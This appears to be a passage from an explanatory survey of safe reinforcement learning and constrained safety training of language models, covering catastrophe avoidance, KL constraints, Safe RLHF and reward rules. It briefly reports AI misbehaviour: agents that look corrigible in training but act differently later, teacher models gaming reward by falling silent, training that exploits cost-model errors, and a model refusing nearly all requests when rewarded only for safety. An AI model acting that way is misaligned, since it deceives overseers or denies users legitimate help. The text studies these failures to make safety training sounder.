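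The oracle must also judge actions correctly. Christiano accepts that a powerful system might take catastrophic actions that look harmless to a human judge, and wants the judge to be a team of people and AI systems that is more competent than the system in training. Building such a team is a separate research problem.

Another assumption is that some policy never produces a catastrophic transcript, whatever the environment does. In a comment on Christiano's post, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah called this a strong assumption. It is false if the oracle evaluates only outcomes and the environment can do anything, because in some environment a pedestrian will end up under a self-driving car's wheels however the car drives. The designer must either limit what the environment can do or have the oracle evaluate the agent's decisions as well as their outcomes.

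A commenter called rmoehn replied that Christiano had chosen the second option. A transcript counts as catastrophic only if the agent made a catastrophically bad decision and its observations were plausible enough that we could expect it to cope. Shah answered that the oracle then has to decide which accidents the agent could have foreseen, and that the post should have stated this requirement. Training would aim to prevent foreseeable catastrophes rather than all catastrophes. This weaker aim may be more sensible because, as rmoehn pointed out, an agent that had to prevent every catastrophe would devote much of its effort to predicting and preventing them instead of doing its task.

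Shah also doubted at first that agents need special training to avoid catastrophes. A *corrigible* agent, one that helps people to oversee and correct it, might know enough to avoid them anyway. Wei Dai, another commenter, objected that an agent can look corrigible in training and behave differently in unfamiliar situations. Dai argued that making an agent corrigible may therefore require training against the worst case, and Shah agreed.

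### Dangers an agent can learn only by suffering them

Sometimes neither the designer nor the agent knows anything about a danger beforehand. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) illustrates this with the "Heaven or Hell" problem. An agent must choose between two actions. One leads to high reward for ever (Heaven) and the other to low reward for ever (Hell), and the agent has no information about which is which. Labelling Hell as catastrophic does not help, because the agent still does not know which action leads there. Trying an action would reveal the answer, but could leave the agent in Hell permanently.

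The researchers' remedy is a *mentor*, such as a doctor supervising an AI surgeon, who shows the agent what to do when it asks. The agent should do almost as well as the mentor while asking less and less often. An earlier paper, *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024), proved that this is impossible in general. In the worst case, an agent whose rate of asking falls to zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, even if the mentor never would. The proof divides possible situations into many small regions, and the agent can't learn the right action in one region from the mentor's answer in another. The agent never asks about most of the regions, so it has to guess there, and the small risks from its wrong guesses add up.

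The positive result requires the mentor's behaviour to follow a pattern that a standard algorithm could learn if mistakes were harmless. It also requires *local generalisation*, meaning that the mentor's action in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. If the distance between two situations is x, copying the mentor's action from one to the other lowers the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most L · x, for some constant L.

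The algorithm predicts the mentor's action and compares the current situation with earlier ones in which the mentor chose that action. If the nearest of these is further away than a threshold ε, the agent asks the mentor. Otherwise it usually acts on its prediction, but sometimes asks at random to keep learning. With L = 0.02 and ε = 0.1, a wrong prediction adds at most 0.002 to the risk, and five add at most 0.01. The designer chooses a smaller ε for longer runs, and the total added risk tends to zero as the planned length of the run grows.

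The 2025 paper extends the guarantee from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward. It compares the agent's reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point, so an agent that falls into Hell does not count as successful just because it does as well as possible there. The average shortfall per step and the fraction of steps on which the agent asks for help both tend to zero, but very slowly when situations have many dimensions. If we ignore constants and logarithms, the upper bound on questions in a million steps is about 32,000 for one dimension and 530,000 for ten.

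The agent learns only from the mentor's actions, so it does not need a list of catastrophes or any reward signal. However, the guarantee is relative to the mentor, so the mentor should almost never cause a catastrophe, though they may be inefficient. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better to avoid an application if no such mentor exists for it.

The agent must also recognise unfamiliar situations without error, which no existing method can do. Plaut and colleagues mention spots on an X-ray that measure 3 and 3.1 millimetres. The two spots usually carry a similar risk of cancer, but if the risk jumps at 3 millimetres, an agent that compares only their sizes will wrongly treat them as alike. It then misses an unlisted danger because its measure of similarity is wrong.

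*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) uses a penalty to decide when an agent should hand control to a mentor. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the agent never receives the penalty, but it starts out believing that a reward of −L is also possible. In familiar situations, experience makes this seem very unlikely. In a new kind of situation, the agent cannot rule out that it will receive −L for ever. The mentor takes over when the agent's expected average reward falls to −1. If L is 999, a 0.2 per cent probability of receiving −L for ever is enough to trigger this.

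Ebtekar and Cohen prove that, if L is large enough, the agent's own policy is never the first to cause any event that a short computer program could recognise. Nobody has to list these events. The mentor only has to know a safe action, whereas the overseer in Saunders and colleagues' experiment had to spot every catastrophic action. But L has to double for each extra bit in the program, and no computer can run the agent exactly as defined. The agent also cannot tell good novelty from bad, so it may be unable to achieve anything that its mentors could not.

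### Staying close to a trusted policy

A designer who cannot list the catastrophes can also require the agent to stay close to a trusted policy, such as the behaviour of someone who avoids them. Designers usually measure the difference with the *KL divergence*. For each action the agent takes, this compares the action's probability under the agent's policy with its probability under the trusted policy, and averages the logarithm of the ratio. If the KL divergence is finite, the agent never takes an action that the trusted policy never takes.

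The designer usually has only a model that imitates the trusted policy. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) shows that a careful imitator, unsure what the person would do in an unfamiliar situation, gives some probability even to actions the person would never take. Suppose it gives a strange action a probability of one in a thousand the first time and 99 per cent for each repetition. Taking the action once adds ln 1,000, or about 6.9 units, to the agent's KL divergence from the imitator, and repeating it 100 times adds only one more unit. An agent limited to 10 units for the whole episode can therefore behave strangely throughout.

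Cohen and colleagues prove that after any simple event that has never happened before, some policy earns nearly the highest possible reward with only a small KL divergence from an idealised imitator. This holds however safely the person being imitated behaved. More training data makes such events rarer, but extremely slowly.

They tested part of the argument on a language model that played a teacher and earned reward when a simulated student's replies sounded positive. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum. With budgets of 10 and 20 units per conversation, the trained teachers used much of the budget early and then mostly said nothing. Another language model chose the original teacher over the 10-unit teacher in 85 per cent of comparisons, and over the 20-unit teacher in 89 per cent. Nothing catastrophic happened, but the limit did not keep the behaviour close to that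 of a human teacher.

Cohen and colleagues propose an imitator that considers several plausible models of the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If one model gives braking 90 per cent and swerving 10 per cent, and another gives the reverse, each action gets 10 per cent and the agent asks for help the remaining 80 per cent of the time. If one of the models is correct, an action the person would never take gets zero probability. The rate of asking tends to zero over time, but there is no practical way yet to compute such an imitator for a large language model. Cohen and colleagues are also reluctant to use a handful of trained networks instead where a catastrophe is possible, because all of them might be wrong about the same action.

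## How does the choice arise in training language models?

A language model writes its answer one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. In reinforcement learning terms, the state is the user's prompt plus whatever the model has already written, the action is the next token, and an episode is one answer. The reward usually arrives with the last token and scores how helpful the whole answer is. A safety cost, if the designer uses one, scores how harmful the answer is.

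Scores for helpfulness and harm both come from human judgement, because no instrument measures either. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare two answers to the same prompt, and a second network, the *reward model*, learns to predict which one they prefer. It gives each answer a score, and scoring 2 points higher than the other answer corresponds to an 88 per cent chance of being preferred. Training then adjusts the language model to increase its score minus β times its KL divergence from the starting model.

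A harmful answer can score higher than a harmless one. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer. One answer refuses and mentions the legal risks, while the other gives a full, well-organized response. People prefer the full response when they judge only helpfulness and the refusal when they judge only harm.

### Safe RLHF

Dai and colleagues had annotators judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately. Annotators marked an answer as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm, then ranked the answers once on each quality. They agreed 69.0 per cent of the time on helpfulness and 66.5 per cent on safety, compared with 61.7 per cent when they gave a single overall preference.

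Dai and colleagues trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a *cost model* on the harm rankings and safety labels. The cost model gives positive numbers to answers it classifies as harmful and negative numbers to the rest. The team wanted every answer to have a cost of at most zero, but they could not guarantee this for all possible answers, so they limited the average cost instead. A Lagrange multiplier weighted the cost against the reward and rose or fell during training, as usual.

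The researchers started with Alpaca-7B, a small open model, and repeated the process three times, with new answers, labels and scoring models in each round. From the second round, they also attacked the model with prompts designed to provoke harmful answers and added the successful prompts to the training set. Human annotators labelled 53.08 per cent of the original model's answers to the test prompts as harmful, and 2.45 per cent of the final model's. Human judges also compared the two models' answers directly. The final model's lead in Elo points, the rating system used in chess, corresponds to winning about 89 per cent of these comparisons on helpfulness and 80 per cent on harmlessness. New training data contributed to these gains, so they do not measure the effect of the constraint alone.

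### Seven fixed weights and an adaptive one

To test the adaptive multiplier, Dai and colleagues also trained models on the reward minus ν times the cost, with ν fixed at 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 100. They call this reward shaping, using the term loosely. GPT-4 then compared each model's answers with those of Alpaca-7B. The two lowest weights improved helpfulness at the expense of harmlessness, and the three highest did the reverse. Weights of 1 and 2 balanced the two better, but not as well as the adaptive multiplier.

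None of these seven fixed weights matched the adaptive multiplier in the experiment, but another might have. In theory, some fixed weight should match it, because the KL term removes the ties between policies that made a fixed penalty fail in the earlier two-state example. With this term, each weight λ has exactly one best policy, which gives every answer a probability proportional to its original probability times e^((R − λC)/β), where R is the answer's reward and C is its cost.

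Suppose a model can either refuse, with a reward and cost of 0, or give a harmful answer, with a reward and cost of 1. It initially does each half the time, and β is 0.1. A penalty weight of 1.46 makes 1 per cent of its answers harmful, and a weight of 1.29 makes 5 per cent harmful. Each limit on the share of harmful answers therefore requires a different weight, and no finite weight reduces that share to zero.

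In *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) use this property to calculate the multiplier in advance by minimising a smooth, convex function. They then train the model without any further constraint. The advantage that Dai and colleagues found for the adaptive method may therefore come from its finding a better weight than the seven fixed weights they tried. It may also come from changing the weight during training, since real training stops short of the exact optimum.

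### When very safe answers offset harmful ones

In most of the robot tasks, a step has a cost of 0 or 1, so an average cost of zero means no unsafe steps. A learned cost can be negative, so very safe answers can offset harmful ones in the average. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls this "safety compensation". If one answer has a cost of −10 and another a cost of 5, the average is −2.5, which meets a limit of zero even though the second answer is harmful.

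RePO counts every negative cost as zero before averaging. The average in the example becomes 2.5, and it can fall to zero only if the second answer becomes safe. The table compares RePO with Safe RLHF on two small models. The first two columns of results come from the learned cost model, and the last comes from GPT-4, partly on different prompts.

| Model and training | Average cost | Safe answers, cost model | Safe answers, GPT-4 |
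|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, before | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Alpaca-7B, Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B, RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, before | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

With Safe RLHF, the Llama model's average cost was well below zero, yet almost a quarter of its answers were unsafe by the same cost model. RePO did better on safety and raised its models' helpfulness reward, whereas Safe RLHF lowered it. RePO still left some answers unsafe. Its penalty weight can only rise, like a multiplier under a budget of zero, so Peng and colleagues cap it, which makes the penalty finite again.

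Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, reject a constraint on every answer because they expect training to become brittle if it has to target the worst violation. Instead, they use a fixed penalty that applies only when the average cost exceeds the limit. If rewards lie between 0 and 10, a penalty weight of 1,000 guarantees that the best policy exceeds the limit by at most 0.01. The fixed weight avoids the need to update a multiplier, but averaging allows safety compensation, in which safe answers offset unsafe ones, so costs of −10 and 5 together incur no penalty.

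Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026), in *Every Sample Counts*, gave each training example its own multiplier. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model to stay close to a helpful but unsafe one, while requiring the probability of a refusal to be above a set level for every unsafe prompt and below another level for every harmless one. On test prompts, the average violation among the worst 5 per cent was 0.32 with a fixed penalty, 0.31 with an average constraint and 0.09 with individual constraints. The individually constrained model refused every unsafe test prompt and lost 5 per cent of its win rate on a helpfulness test. A model trained with an average constraint to reach the same refusal rate lost 9 per cent.

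Hounie and colleagues also tested whether a larger penalty or a tighter average limit would be enough. In a separate task, ranking search results, both reduced the average violation but left the largest violations almost unchanged. A single weight pushed easy examples far inside the limit without bringing the hard ones within it. However, individual multipliers are assigned only to training prompts, so safety on a new prompt depends on how well the model generalises.

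A designer can also constrain the distribution of costs. In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) rank the costs of the trained model's answers and of a reference model's answers, and compare them rank by rank. Ideally, the trained model would have a lower cost at every rank, including among the worst answers. Their practical constraint is weaker, because it adds up the improvements and ignores any ranks where the cost has risen. If the cost falls by 2 for half of the answers and rises by 10 for the worst 1 per cent, the improvement counted by the constraint is 1. Giving the worst ranks more weight increases the effect of improvements there, but the constraint still ignores increases in cost.

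### Sum, product or threshold

Some developers combine helpfulness and safety in one reward without stating a limit. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI did this for GPT-5. For safety-related prompts, one model scores an answer's helpfulness *h* and another scores its safety *s*, both from 0 to 1, and the reward is *h* × *s*. A refusal can get a high helpfulness score if it gives a good explanation and offers useful alternatives.

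*Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from the developers of the Qwen models, uses thresholds. A safe answer that is not a refusal receives its helpfulness score, a refusal receives at most −5, and an unsafe answer receives at most −10. *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) mostly uses the third possibility, a sum. A safe answer to a harmful prompt earns up to 1.5 points, and certain faults bring deductions of 0.4.

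The table applies the three kinds of rule to four invented answers. The sum counts helpfulness double.

| Answer | *h* | *s* | Sum, 2*h* + *s* | Product, *h* × *s* | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed harmful instructions | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | −10 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 1.2 | 0.1 | −5 |
| Safe alternative | 0.6 | 1 | 2.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Slightly too much detail | 0.9 | 0.8 | 2.6 | 0.72 | 0.9 or −10 |

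With these weights, the sum ranks harmful instructions above a bare refusal, but other weights could reverse that order. The product and the threshold both rank harmful instructions last. Under the product, helpfulness can still outweigh a minor violation, as the last row shows. Under the threshold, the result for that answer depends entirely on whether the classifier labels it unsafe.

The product also gives a completely useless refusal the same reward of 0 as a severe violation. OpenAI's credit for constructive refusals therefore matters for safety as well as for the user, because it gives the model a rewarded alternative to a harmful answer.

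Neither rule is a strict constraint when the model is unsure how the grader will judge an answer. Under the product, an answer with *h* = 1 and a probability *p* of a zero safety score has an expected reward of 1 − *p*, so it beats a safe alternative worth 0.6 whenever *p* is below 40 per cent. Under the threshold rule, an answer worth 5 if safe and −10 if unsafe beats a safe alternative worth 2 whenever the risk is below 20 per cent. A designer can reduce the risk that the threshold rule tolerates by making the −10 more negative, but the product has no such setting.

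OpenAI compared its method with training that rewarded correct refusals, using two otherwise matched models and about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users. The new method improved safety on prompts with both harmless and harmful uses, and safety was similar on other prompts. On malicious prompts, its safe answers scored more than one point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. Human reviewers rated 90 per cent of its answers safe, against 87 per cent for the refusal-trained model, and more often judged its answers to be the more helpful ones. The two methods also used different example answers in training, so the experiment does not show whether multiplying reward terms works better than adding them.

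When the Qwen developers rewarded a 4-billion-parameter model only for safety, with no helpfulness score, its safety rate was 100 per cent as measured by WildGuard, an outside classifier, but it refused 96.6 per cent of the time. With the threshold rule, the safety rate was 98.1 per cent and the refusal rate 5.3 per cent. When a larger Qwen model was used as the judge instead, the safety rate under the threshold rule was only 86.5 per cent.

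Anthropic makes a similar division in its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, although the document describes how the models should behave and is not a reward formula. Anthropic wants Claude to weigh most considerations together, but sets "hard constraints" on a few things Claude should never do. It says fixed rules make behaviour more predictable and easier to test, but can work badly in unforeseen situations.

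### Which results about states carry over?

Some of the theory fits text better than robots. Adding a token to a text has only one possible result, so no outside disturbance can push the model into a harmful answer. The model can also nearly always stop or refuse, so most unfinished answers are viable states. An answer becomes irrecoverable once it contains the harmful information, because nothing the model adds later removes it. Since the penalty arrives at the end of a fairly short episode, a designer can leave it undiscounted, which avoids the enormous penalties that distant failures can require. But like the agents with an entropy bonus, a model that samples its tokens at random keeps some probability of a harmful answer under any finite penalty.

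Results that depend on a known failure set carry over less well to language models. A collision sensor can be wrong, but people rarely disagree about what a collision is. Safety datasets, however, differ on what counts as unsafe. When one Qwen3Guard model treated controversial prompts as unsafe, its accuracy score was 90.9 on a strict dataset and 67.9 on a more permissive one. When it treated them as safe, the scores were 75.3 and 80.2, respectively.

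A learned cost model also makes mistakes that a sensor would not. The cost model from the last round of Dai and colleagues' training classified 85.88 per cent of test answers correctly as safe or unsafe. Pandit and colleagues found that Safe RLHF's cost model reacted to particular words. It classified as unsafe both a reply that told a novelist to call a locksmith and a refusal that described an attack as "dangerous and unethical". They attribute part of this to the ranking data. Five answers to one prompt produce ten comparisons but only five safety labels, so training the model to rank one harmless answer below another can push the lower-ranked answer's cost above zero. As with other learned classifiers, training can then exploit the cost model's errors.

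A limit on a learned cost is also harder to interpret than a limit on crashes. Ramirez and colleagues favour constraints partly because outsiders can check a stated level. But an average cost of −5 has no meaning outside the model that produced it, so a limit on the share of answers that people judge harmful would be easier to check.

The text may not contain the information that determines whether an answer is safe. Yuan and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3 model two differently worded requests for the same details about igniting a pyrotechnic material from a distance. The model answered the more technical request in full and refused the other. A fireworks technician and an attacker could send identical prompts, and the state would be the same for both. OpenAI therefore judges whether the answer would make harm materially easier, which also limits what the technician can learn.
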